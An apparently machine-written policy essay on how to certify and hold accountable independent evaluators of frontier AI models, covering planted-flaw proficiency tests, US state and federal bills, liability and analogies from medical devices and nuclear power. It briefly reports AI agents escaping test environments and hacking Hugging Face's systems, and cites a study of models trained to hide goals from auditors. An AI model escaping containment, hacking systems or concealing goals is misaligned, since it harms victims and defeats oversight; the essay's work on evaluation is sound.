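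Some conflicts of interest are easy to find. The paper endorses guidance by Stosz and colleagues (2025) that anyone who owns shares in a developer, or has a close relative who does, should not help evaluate that developer. It would also bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, much as US law restricts financial auditors. Under that rule, Goodfire could not both help OpenAI debug its training runs and serve as OpenAI's official evaluator. Social ties are harder to deal with. Evaluators and developers' staff often know each other and share views about which risks matter, so they may overlook the same dangers. A certifier has no good way to measure these ties, and a strict rule against them would exclude many of the few people with the right skills.

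Security is easier to test directly. A certifier can hire specialists to try to break into the evaluator's systems and steal a developer's secrets. After the escapes of 2026, the certifier should also check that nothing can get out of the test environment, for instance by placing a harmless program inside and seeing whether it reaches the internet.

The hardest thing to check is whether a method measures what the evaluator claims. In forensic science, for example, American dentists who matched bite marks to suspects could be certified by a professional board, and courts accepted their testimony for decades. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology concluded that bite-mark analysis fell far short of scientific standards. The dentists may have followed their training exactly, but there was no good evidence that the method worked.

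A certifier could approve an AI evaluator to report that a model can do something dangerous long before it could approve anyone to report that a model is safe. If a model breaks into a practice network during a test, the evaluator knows it can break into that network. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have given it poor tools or too little time. There is also no accepted method for showing that a model will never work covertly against its developer.

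### From standard-setter to evaluator

In established fields, several organizations share the work of vouching for testers. A standard-setter writes the requirements, an accreditor examines certifiers against them, and a certifier examines companies or people. Laboratories don't need a certifier, because the accreditor examines them directly. Many of the standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which work together.

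| Link | Companies' management of AI | Testing laboratories | Individual AI evaluators, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ISO/IEC 42001 for the company, 42006 for its auditor | ISO/IEC 17025 | Not yet written |
| Accreditor | A national body, such as ANAB in the United States | A national body, such as UKAS in Britain | An existing or new accreditor |
| Certifier | An audit firm, such as Schellman | None | A professional association |
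| Who receives the final approval | A company, such as Anthropic | The laboratory | The evaluator |

ISO/IEC 17025 is the closest fit for evaluators who run tests. It requires a laboratory to show that it is impartial, has competent staff and working equipment, and knows how uncertain its results are. A laboratory using a published standard method has to show that it can carry out the method properly. A laboratory that invented its own method also has to validate it by providing evidence that it suits its intended use. Accreditation covers a list of particular tests.

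AI evaluators invent most of their methods, so validating those methods would be most of the work of accreditation. An evaluator could probably now validate a set of automated cyber tasks with clear right answers, but not a method for judging whether a model has hidden goals. An honest accreditor would therefore accredit today's evaluators for only a few methods.

ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for firms that audit a company's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI. Schellman, an auditor accredited by ANAB, certified Anthropic's management system in January 2025, six months before ISO and IEC published 42006. Such a certificate is evidence that a company has procedures and follows them, but not that its models are safe or that its auditor can test a model. An evaluator who both tests models and audits companies would need to meet a standard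 for each.

Evaluators have also begun to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association whose members include METR and Transluce, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. It is a useful checklist for judging agreements like those OpenAI signed in November, but it covers the terms of an evaluation more than the evaluator's skill. The forum's members shouldn't decide who meets the standard, because they could use that power to keep out competitors.

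### Proficiency tests with planted flaws

The most direct way to test whether an evaluator can find flaws is to plant some. In a proficiency test, an organiser gives several laboratories the same sample, whose correct result it already knows, and compares their results. ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organisers. For AI, the sample could be a model trained to misbehave in certain ways, or a set of company records with deliberate gaps.

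A pass mark that required finding all ten planted flaws would usually fail an evaluator that misses one flaw in five, even though that evaluator may be among the best available. It would find all ten only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The table shows how often three evaluators would pass under different rules, assuming that the flaws are equally hard to find and that missing one doesn't make an evaluator more likely to miss another.

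| Pass mark | Finds 95% of flaws | Finds 80% | Finds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 60% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 8 of 10 | 99% | 68% | 5% |
| 7 of 10 | Over 99% | 88% | 17% |
| 14 of 20 | Over 99% | 91% | 6% |

A pass mark of 70% works much better with twenty flaws than with ten. The weak evaluator's chance of passing falls from 17% to 6%, and the good evaluator's rises slightly. But if the flaws resemble each other, twenty may be little better than ten, because an evaluator that misses one will tend to miss the rest. The organiser also has to include some sound models and count false alarms, or an evaluator could pass by reporting flaws everywhere.

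*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues, describes a similar exercise that researchers at Anthropic ran in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but not see its internals or training data, did not. A proficiency result therefore applies only to the level of access the evaluator had in the test. An evaluator that finds 90% of flaws with white-box access might find far fewer with black-box access, which is all that many developers offer.

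*Key Institutional Considerations* suggests slipping some models with planted flaws into routine work, so that evaluators can't make a special effort for the test. A developer would have to help, since evaluators would notice a model that no developer had submitted. More fundamentally, organisers can plant only the flaws they know how to create, so a perfect score doesn't guarantee that an evaluator would notice a new kind of danger. The planted models would also have to stay secret and be replaced as evaluators learned about them. A public institute is well placed to supply them because it doesn't compete for evaluation fees.

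### What the laws require

Three US states passed laws on evaluators in 2026, each taking a different approach. Illinois made audits compulsory for large developers but created no body to approve the auditors. California set up an approval process that no developer has to use. Connecticut is trying a small pilot. Virginia has commissioned a study of the idea, and an Ohio bill would have the state's attorney general issue voluntary licences.

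GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains the full text of California's main law. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, in June and a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July. The laws and bills call approved evaluators independent verification organizations (IVOs).

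| Law or proposal | Who approves evaluators | Which developers must use one | From when | How an evaluator loses its status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (enacted) | Government Operations Agency | None | Agency must set criteria by 1 January 2028 | Agency may suspend or end it, for instance over a conflict of interest, a false statement or a security lapse |
| California AB 1405 (enacted) | The same agency keeps a register of auditors | None | Register due by 1 January 2029 | A 2025 version let the public report misconduct to the agency |
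| Connecticut HB 5222 (enacted) | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five | None | Law passed in May 2026 | *Key Institutional Considerations* lists no grounds |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Nobody, but auditors must be competent and financially independent | Large frontier developers, every year | 2028 | There is no status to lose |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years; reports at least every six months | One year after the first licence for an IVO with room for the work | Compulsory if, for instance, it loses its independence, its methods become obsolete or models it verified prove too risky |
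| Great American AI Act (draft) | Director of CAISI | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue, twice a year | One year after enactment | Much the same grounds |

California's law was much stronger in its earlier versions, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves. In the first, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and a certificate would have helped a developer defend itself in court. A later version would have created a state commission to write the safety standards. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September only tells an agency to decide who qualifies as an IVO. An IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, provided the amount doesn't depend on the result.

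AB 1405 may only allow AI auditors to register with the state. *Key Institutional Considerations* describes the bill as requiring registration, but a June copy on CalMatters uses the word "allowing". Even a register is expensive. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that running the scheme, as then drafted, would cost $5–10 million a year, the upper end of which is nearly CAISI's whole budget.

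Newsom soon decided the timetable was too slow. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that an executive order of 18 September brought the IVO criteria forward to 1 May 2027 and key work on the register to 1 December 2027. The order also set up a group of four experts. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists the questions assigned to the group, including whether developers should have to host an IVO on site.

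The experts' recommendations, published on 18 November, go well beyond SB 813. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, they call for California to license evaluators, revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise, and consider having state officials assign evaluations. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing against them during training, development and deployment. None of this is law yet, and legislators could not introduce bills until they returned on 7 December.

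### The federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act has a stricter test for evaluators than any of the state laws, and it may be too strict to work, because no evaluator using today's methods could honestly promise what it requires. Before granting a licence, the under secretary must find every element of the applicant's plan adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach an "acceptable" level of risk, which the bill defines as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe.

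A cautious official might therefore license nobody. The largest developers would then never have to hire an IVO, because that duty begins only a year after the first licence goes to an IVO with capacity for the work. A less cautious official could make the finding anyway, and the public would believe that the government had confirmed something it had no way of knowing. Congress could fix this by requiring evidence that a plan is competent and describes its limits honestly, which an official can judge.

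The bill would also require audits that don't depend on licences. This requirement covers a wider group of developers, those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Within a year of enactment, they would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The auditor must be competent and have no financial interest in the developer. The requirement is much like the Illinois law, and existing auditors could begin most of the work.

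The bill improves on the draft's revocation rule by protecting evaluators whose advice a developer ignored. Under the draft, an IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be too risky. The bill makes an exception for an IVO that identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

The draft would have had CAISI both license evaluators and evaluate models itself. *Key Institutional Considerations* opposes this combination because it creates a conflict of interest. CAISI might, for instance, favour evaluators whose methods resemble its own. The bill moves licensing to the new under secretary, but creates that position in a single line of its definitions, a weakness that the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises. The under secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write the licensing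 rules.

The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu had called for a vote. The full draft has not become a bill, though the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the FRONTIER Act as the text for one part of it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January, the sponsors will have to start again. If the bill passes, it would stop states from passing new laws on third-party audits of frontier developers, including any based on the California recommendations. In a September blog post quoted by the news site CIO Dive, OpenAI said it would prefer federal requirements but described California's laws as a step in the right direction.

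### Certify now, or wait for better methods

Many researchers worry that certification will come too early. Their argument runs as follows:

- People treat a certificate as evidence that an evaluator's findings are reliable.
- The findings are reliable only if the methods are valid.
- For many AI risks, nobody has validated a method.
- A certificate would therefore give the findings more authority than they deserve.

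The danger is greatest when the certifier checks only paperwork. Suppose a quarter of the evaluators that apply are competent, and the certifier approves 95% of them but also 70% of the rest. Only about 31% of approved evaluators would be competent, which is barely better than picking an applicant at random. If the certifier instead used the proficiency test with twenty planted flaws, and competent evaluators found 80% of the flaws while the rest found 50%, 84% of approved evaluators would be competent, though the two certificates could look the same to a reader.

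Early rules can also make evaluations shallower. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. His colleague Miranda Bogen told CIO Dive that safety audits work best when auditors have a defined standard to check against, although she welcomed California's laws as a first step.

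Others think that waiting to certify evaluators leaves each developer to decide for itself who is competent. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that they will be invited back. METR takes no fees from developers, so the pressure is presumably worse for evaluators that do. In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators.

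Waiting may not even produce better methods, because people learn which methods work by using them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying in 2024 that it was not yet obvious which standards would be appropriate, and that the way to learn was to build a prototype and gather evidence. By June 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory testing by a qualified third party for cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

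Supporters of the FRONTIER Act think licensing evaluators can avoid locking in immature methods. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, praises the bill for licensing organisations instead of writing technical standards into law. Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, wants verifiers to compete and to lose their licences when their work "does not hold up in the field". This would keep the methods flexible, but it relies on somebody noticing bad work. Catastrophes are rare, and a lenient evaluator could approve several dangerous models before one of them did visible harm. To discover poor work sooner, the government would need to repeat evaluators' tests or plant flaws for them to find.

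### Staged designation

*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes a compromise in which designation begins with what a certifier can verify today and becomes more demanding as the science improves. A workable version would have three stages:

1. The designating body checks expertise, conflicts of interest, security and quality procedures, and approves each evaluator for named kinds of work.
2. Once proficiency tests exist, evaluators have to pass them to keep their status.
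3. Once researchers have validated a method for a particular claim, evaluators who make that claim have to use it.

The designating body would keep re-examining some of each evaluator's finished work, including a random sample, the highest-stakes evaluations and any that drew credible complaints. It could accept the work, require corrections or find it seriously deficient. An evaluator that failed repeatedly would get no new assignments and have its status reviewed. The body would need to scale its paperwork requirements to each evaluator's size, since a three-person specialist firm cannot maintain a compliance department.

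This answers most of the objection about false authority, but only if readers can tell which stage an evaluator has reached. A first-stage certificate should state that nobody has tested the evaluator's ability to find flaws. The evaluator's reports should state when no validated method exists for a question. Developers shouldn't be able to advertise an evaluator's status as proof that their models are safe. SB 813 already requires the state to publish a notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any model.

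The other risk is that the first stage becomes permanent. Established evaluators would have little reason to ask for harder tests, and officials might have other priorities. Giving the first stage a fixed expiry date would help, because evaluators could then keep working only if the second stage existed. SB 813 could accommodate such a scheme, since it requires the agency to review its criteria regularly and update them as best practice changes.

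### American electrical laboratories

OSHA's system for recognizing private electrical testing laboratories is a mature example of evaluator certification. Its early rules named only two laboratories, UL and Factory Mutual. A rival, MET Laboratories, sued, and in 1988 OSHA opened recognition to any laboratory that could meet its criteria. A law that named METR or Apollo Research as official evaluators would likewise exclude other qualified organizations.

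A recognised laboratory must be able to do the tests, inspect factories that use its mark, stay independent of the manufacturers, and handle complaints. OSHA recognises each laboratory only for listed test standards and sites, audits it, and requires it to renew its recognition. Manufacturers still choose and pay their laboratory, but a laboratory that becomes lenient risks losing its recognition.

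OSHA's scheme depends on detailed test standards that other organisations have written over many decades. Two competent laboratories testing the same power tool should reach the same result, so OSHA can tell when one of them is wrong. AI has few tests like this. An AI agency could copy OSHA's practice of approving laboratories one test at a time, but its list of tests would be short for several years. It would also need more staff or have to accept long delays, because a new electrical laboratory can wait well over a year for recognition.

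### Europe's medical-device certifiers

The European Union quickly raised its standards for notified bodies, the private certifiers that must approve most medical devices before they can be sold there. After a scandal over breast implants that one of these bodies had overseen, governments began to inspect them more strictly, and a 2017 regulation required all of them to reapply for designation.

Around 80 notified bodies existed in 2012. Only about 20 had their new designation when the regulation took effect in May 2021, a year late. Some of the missing bodies were probably weak, and the regulation was partly meant to remove them. But the remaining bodies had to examine both new devices and those already on the market, under rules that required more evidence for each.

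By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the new rules and received 1,990 certificates. The European Commission estimated that the number of certificates issued might reach 7,000 by May 2024, while nearly 23,000 old ones were due to expire by then. Hospitals risked losing devices that nobody thought unsafe. In March 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028 to get new certificates, depending on the device's risk.

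AI has far fewer evaluators to lose. Suppose six developers each need a report every six months, and each report takes one team three months. Three teams could just manage the twelve reports a year. If only two had licences, four reports a year would go undone, and lawmakers would be under pressure to delay the requirement or approve an unsuitable evaluator. It would be safer to let existing evaluators continue under first-stage status while the agency examined them, starting with those that do the most important work. The FRONTIER Act avoids an initial queue by waiting for an IVO with spare capacity, but one such IVO is enough for every developer's time limit to start.

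### Accepting another country's certificate

Developers sell the same model in many countries, so requiring evaluators to get separate approval in each would be wasteful. Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio. O'Shaughnessy doubts that an international framework can work before the United States has a domestic one.

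Laboratories are already certified by accreditors, and accreditors in more than 100 countries belong to an international arrangement, begun in 2000, under which they inspect each other's work and accept each other's accreditations. But governments don't always accept these accreditations. In 1998 the United States and the EU agreed to accept each other's safety certificates for several kinds of product. For electrical goods, the US regulator OSHA insisted on assessing the European laboratories itself, and the EU suspended that part of the agreement a few years later.

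The United States and the European Union had more success with drug factories. Before accepting European inspections, the FDA examined each EU country's inspectors. It approved the first eight countries in 2017 and the last in July 2019. The process was slow, but each side learned how the other worked.

Shared recognition also lets evaluators seek approval in the country with the weakest standards. If ten countries each independently had a 10% chance of approving a lenient evaluator, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one of them did, and the rest would have to accept it. Europe's medical device regulation had the same weakness, because approval from any one certifier, known as a notified body, opened the whole European market. In 2012 reporters from the BMJ and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with the same faults as one already withdrawn, and found certifiers willing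 to help it towards approval.

Accepting a foreign finding that an evaluator is competent is much less risky than accepting that evaluator's verdict on a model. Britain, for example, could accept an American accreditation for a set of cyber tests and still decide for itself whether a model's results were good enough for release in Britain. SB 813 takes a small step in this direction by directing California's agency to accept, where practicable, audits that companies commissioned under similar requirements elsewhere. Before going further, governments should observe each other's accreditors and give foreign evaluators the same planted-flaw tests they give their own evaluators. They should also keep the right to repeat an evaluation and to stop recognising an evaluator that does badly. Certified evaluators would still need a national security clearance to work with classified material.

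## Who acts on the results and answers for mistakes

An evaluator may find that a model can break into well-defended networks, but the decision whether to release it also depends on who would use it, how good its safeguards are, and how much danger the public should accept in return for its benefits. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* treats evaluators' findings as "evidence, not verdicts" and leaves regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide what follows from them.

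There are good reasons to separate testing from deciding what to do about the results. An evaluator's expertise in testing doesn't give it the authority to decide how much risk other people should run. If its report alone could stop a launch, the developer would also have more reason to pressure the evaluator. But the separation works only if someone else has the power to act on the results, and in the United States that is usually still the developer.

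### When the evaluator's threshold settles the matter

Suppose the developer with three weeks to check an alarming cyber result has promised not to release any model that can break into a certain practice network. The new model succeeds in one attempt out of five. With one attempt, it has an 80% chance of failing, but with ten, it has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the promise doesn't specify the number of attempts, the evaluator in practice decides whether the model is released. Whoever is responsible for the release decision should therefore set the number of attempts, the tools and the time in advance, and ask for a success rate instead of a pass or fail.

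The draft Great American AI Act in the U.S. House of Representatives would also ask the evaluator to make a value judgement about whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Evaluators could disagree about this in ways that more testing would not settle. Suppose two evaluators agree that a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage, an expected loss of $5 billion. One counts all $20 billion of the model's expected benefits and approves the precautions. The other counts only the $2 billion that the model adds beyond what models already on sale provide, and rejects them.

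Anthropic has proposed a bill that would give evaluators a different kind of power. As *Key Institutional Considerations* describes it, the government could act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. If the evaluator was unsure, or had too little access to tell, the government could be unable to act. It would be safer to let the government act on other evidence too, including a developer's refusal to cooperate.

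### Keeping facts out of politics

Andrew Freedman of Fathom thinks licensed evaluators (IVOs) could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Governments would set the standards, and the evaluators would check whether AI systems meet them. Scholl calls this fanciful. He points out that vaccines are politically contested even though they are safe, and Freedman offers no reason why AI testing would fare better.

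The vaccine example shows that people may reject sound findings, but not that politics corrupted the findings. Independent evaluators could still be worth having if officials could not dictate their results, even if half the country refused to believe those results. Scholl's objection is harder to answer when evaluators also make the value judgement, as they would under the draft Act, because politicians would then have good reason to fight over who gets a licence.

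Scholl also notes that Fathom's evaluators would have little power of their own. An earlier version of the idea, by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic, would have let private regulators impose penalties on developers. Under Fathom's version, an evaluator can punish a developer only by refusing to certify it, and may lose a paying client by doing so.

### Making evaluators answerable

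Evaluators will sometimes be wrong. A government can make them answer for it by taking away their status, letting the people they harmed sue them, or publishing enough of their work for others to find the mistakes.

Officials can withdraw a licence before anybody gets hurt, but they have to look for bad work, and withdrawal doesn't compensate victims. The penalty may also come too late to matter. Scholl argues that the credit-rating agencies had no reason to behave better before 2008, because any penalties were a decade away and refusing business would have lost them customers immediately.

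*Key Institutional Considerations* would punish leaks more harshly than errors, which would protect developers better than it protects the public. Evaluators that mishandle a developer's secrets would lose their status and face further legal consequences, while those that do poor work would risk losing their status only if the failure was serious or repeated.

The paper's plan for disclosure is more balanced. The developer and the body that oversees evaluators would receive the full report, as would a regulator or court if the developer needed to correct something. Businesses that use the model would learn how it performs in their own settings. The public would get a statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limits. Readers could tell from this statement if the evaluator had tested the wrong thing, but not if it had run the tests badly.

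Even if evaluators' reports are published in full, they cover only what evaluators get to see. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the public learned of the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to reveal them, and that no independent institution would have found them. Their claim is slightly overstated, since Hugging Face had announced the attack on its systems before OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers. But victims may not notice an intrusion, so the law should also require developers to report incidents.

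### The PIP breast implants

European courts have already considered whether victims can sue a certifier. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants certified by TÜV Rheinland, a German testing firm that acted as its notified body. PIP secretly filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel listed in its documents. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported ruptures. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants, and the company soon went bankrupt.

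TÜV Rheinland's job was to check PIP's design documents and quality system. It visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, but never tested an implant or examined the company's business records. PIP's staff hid the industrial gel before the inspectors arrived.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records. But if it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all necessary steps. The court also said that certifiers exist to protect patients, but left it to national law whether patients could sue them.

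National courts then reached different conclusions. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because nobody had shown that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties. In 2020 the same court ruled in another PIP case that a certifier could in principle be liable, and sent the case back to a lower court. In France, a court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court disagreed in 2015, and the top court overturned the appeal ruling in 2018. The Paris appeal court found the firm negligent in May 2021, 11 years after the discovery.

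If a certifier has to investigate only when it sees warning signs, it can benefit from not looking for them. TÜV Rheinland might have found such signs in the invoices, but it had no general duty to read them. European law now requires notified bodies to make a surprise visit at least once every five years and to test samples. A developer could deceive an AI evaluator in much the same way by giving it one version of a model and releasing another. The evaluator could detect this with very little effort by comparing digital fingerprints of the two files, provided it has the right to inspect the released version.

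### Immunity for evaluators

The draft Great American AI Act would spare American evaluators almost all such lawsuits. If a catastrophic risk from a model came true, people could sue a licensed IVO that had assessed the model only for willful misconduct, and only in cases of death or serious physical injury. They would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that followed the rules could not be guilty of it. A hospital chain that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack that hurt nobody could not sue the evaluator, even if the evaluator had lied, but it could still try to sue the developer.

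The drafters took their definition of willful misconduct from a 2005 law that protects suppliers of vaccines and other treatments in public health emergencies. One clause of the draft still refers to the "covered countermeasure administered to" the victim. The 2005 law also created a fund for people seriously injured by such products, but the draft creates none for victims of AI.

The draft would also weaken disclosure by exempting audit reports from freedom-of-information requests. The remaining check on evaluators would be the threat of losing their licence, but the licensing scheme would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. As that date approached, the threat would weaken because evaluators would have less future work to lose.

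To see how immunity affects how carefully an evaluator tests, suppose an extra month of testing would cost it $500,000 and cut the chance of missing a dangerous flaw from 1% to 0.5%. If the flaw would do $1 billion of harm, the extra month prevents an expected $5 million of harm, so its benefit to the public far exceeds its cost. The table shows what the month is worth to the evaluator if its licence is worth $20 million and a liable evaluator owes a fifth of the harm.

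| Legal position | Most that the evaluator and its insurer can lose | Value to them of the extra month |
|---|---|---|
| Immune | $20 million (the licence) | $100,000 |
| Liable, with assets of $10 million and no insurance | $30 million | $150,000 |
| Liable and fully insured | $220 million | $1.1 million |

Immunity removes a reason to take care, but that reason was already weak for a small evaluator, which can't lose more money than it has. The extra month is financially worthwhile only with insurance, because an insurer with $200 million at stake would demand it or charge more. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* goes further and proposes requiring liability insurance instead of licensed verifiers, so that whoever judges the risk has its own capital at stake. However, insurers have little experience of AI disasters and no financial reason to care about losses above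 the policy limit.

Supporters of immunity worry that without it nobody would do the work. Even after the extra month, the insured evaluator in the example would face an expected bill of $1 million for each evaluation. If the flaw could do $100 billion of harm, the expected bill would be $100 million, far more than the fee would probably cover. Similarly, in 1976 insurers refused to cover the makers of a swine flu vaccine, who would not supply it until Congress made the federal government the defendant in their place.

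That history supports limiting evaluators' liability, but it doesn't justify leaving victims with nothing. In Germany, for example, the auditor of a listed company owes at most €16 million for ordinary carelessness, but there is no cap for gross negligence. Congress could set a similar cap for AI evaluators, require them to carry insurance up to that amount, and create a fund, financed by developers, to pay victims whose losses exceed it.

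The draft's successor, the FRONTIER Act, seems to keep the immunity. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, describes broad protection for evaluators and a narrow federal right to sue. The bill is better than the draft on disclosure, at least for its yearly compliance audits. Its text in the U.S. House of Representatives requires developers to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit within 30 days.

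Connecticut's pilot helps developers rather than evaluators, by letting a company that passes verification obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This is much weaker than immunity, because a judge or jury can still find the company careless, and the victim's lawyers can attack the evaluator's methods. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* presents "legal clarity" as one reward that would persuade companies to volunteer. The same reward would also attract them to lenient evaluators if they can choose their own. A court should therefore give a certificate little weight unless the developer discloses who chose the evaluator and what access it had.

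### What the White House Accord asks

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence leaves the decisions with the developers. President Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page text, under which each company agrees to:

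- monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways;
- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same thing;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord has no legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it adds no regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that it names no common auditor or testing method, though the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. The text says it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law later. Trump seemed in no hurry to do so. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’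 AI Accord* quotes him praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

The outside auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. A developer whose monitoring was designed to catch one kind of attack could pass even if a different kind posed the greater danger. Under the draft Great American AI Act, evaluators would also judge whether the precautions are adequate.

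### What made self-regulation work in nuclear power

Self-regulation can work under the right conditions. Within nine months of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect and rate each plant about every two years. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shares them among the industry's chief executives, so an executive whose plant is badly run has to face peers who know its rating.

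The executives also have money at stake. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. By law, if an accident does more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute.

Peer pressure was not always enough. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) criticised the management of Pennsylvania's Peach Bottom plant for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left the following year. Joseph Rees describes the case in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and concludes that INPO depends on the regulator's backing.

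American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, which suggests they were much better run by 2000. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the regulator became stricter over the same period, so it is hard to say how much.

| Condition | US nuclear power | Advanced AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Peer inspection | Every plant, about every two years | None under the Accord, only meetings about standards |
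| Shared cost of a disaster | Every reactor owner contributes | No common fund, though a disaster could damage the whole industry's reputation |
| Insurance tied to inspection | Yes | Not required |
| Safety lessons that companies can share | Mostly, because few competed for customers when INPO began | Difficult, because the same details may help a rival |
| Regulator able to stop operations | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The European Commission, but no US federal regulator |

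The easiest way for AI developers to copy INPO's inspections is to use outside evaluators, who can keep one company's secrets from another. Developers could also agree among themselves to tie insurance to the results, but only governments can supply the regulator. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the FRONTIER Act would let the US commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a vote in December. Unless Congress grants such a power, an American evaluator that confirms the alarming cyber result in three weeks will report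 it to a committee of the developer's own board.

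## How testing capacity grew in the COVID-19 emergency

A three-week test is possible only if a qualified evaluator is free to start. Surge capacity is testing capacity that is held in reserve or can be expanded quickly when demand suddenly rises. In 2020 governments needed far more COVID-19 testing than any country had, and they divided the work between public agencies and private companies in several ways. Official inquiries later examined some of these efforts in detail, so the evidence about them is better than for most emergency schemes.

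### Why ordinary contracts leave nothing in reserve

Most testing contracts pay for completed tests, which gives firms a reason to stay busy. Suppose an evaluation team costs $1 million a year whether or not it has work. If it is busy 80% of the time, it can do about 14 three-week tests a year and break even by charging $72,000 for each. If it keeps half its time free, it can do fewer than nine and has to charge about $115,000, so it will lose clients who choose on price to the busier team.

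Those clients then have to wait. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait before a test starts is u/(1 − u) times the average length of a test, where u is the share of time the evaluator is busy. The table applies this formula to tests that take three weeks on average, and also shows the wait when four evaluators share one queue.

| Share of time busy | Average wait, one evaluator | Average wait, four sharing a queue |
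|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 weeks | 0.3 weeks |
| 80% | 12 weeks | 2.2 weeks |
| 90% | 27 weeks | 5.9 weeks |

The model assumes that requests arrive randomly at a steady average rate, that evaluators take them in order, and that nobody gives up waiting. It also assumes that test lengths follow an exponential distribution, so some tests take much longer than others. If every test took exactly three weeks, the average wait for a single evaluator who is busy 80% of the time would be six weeks instead of twelve, which is still twice as long as the test.

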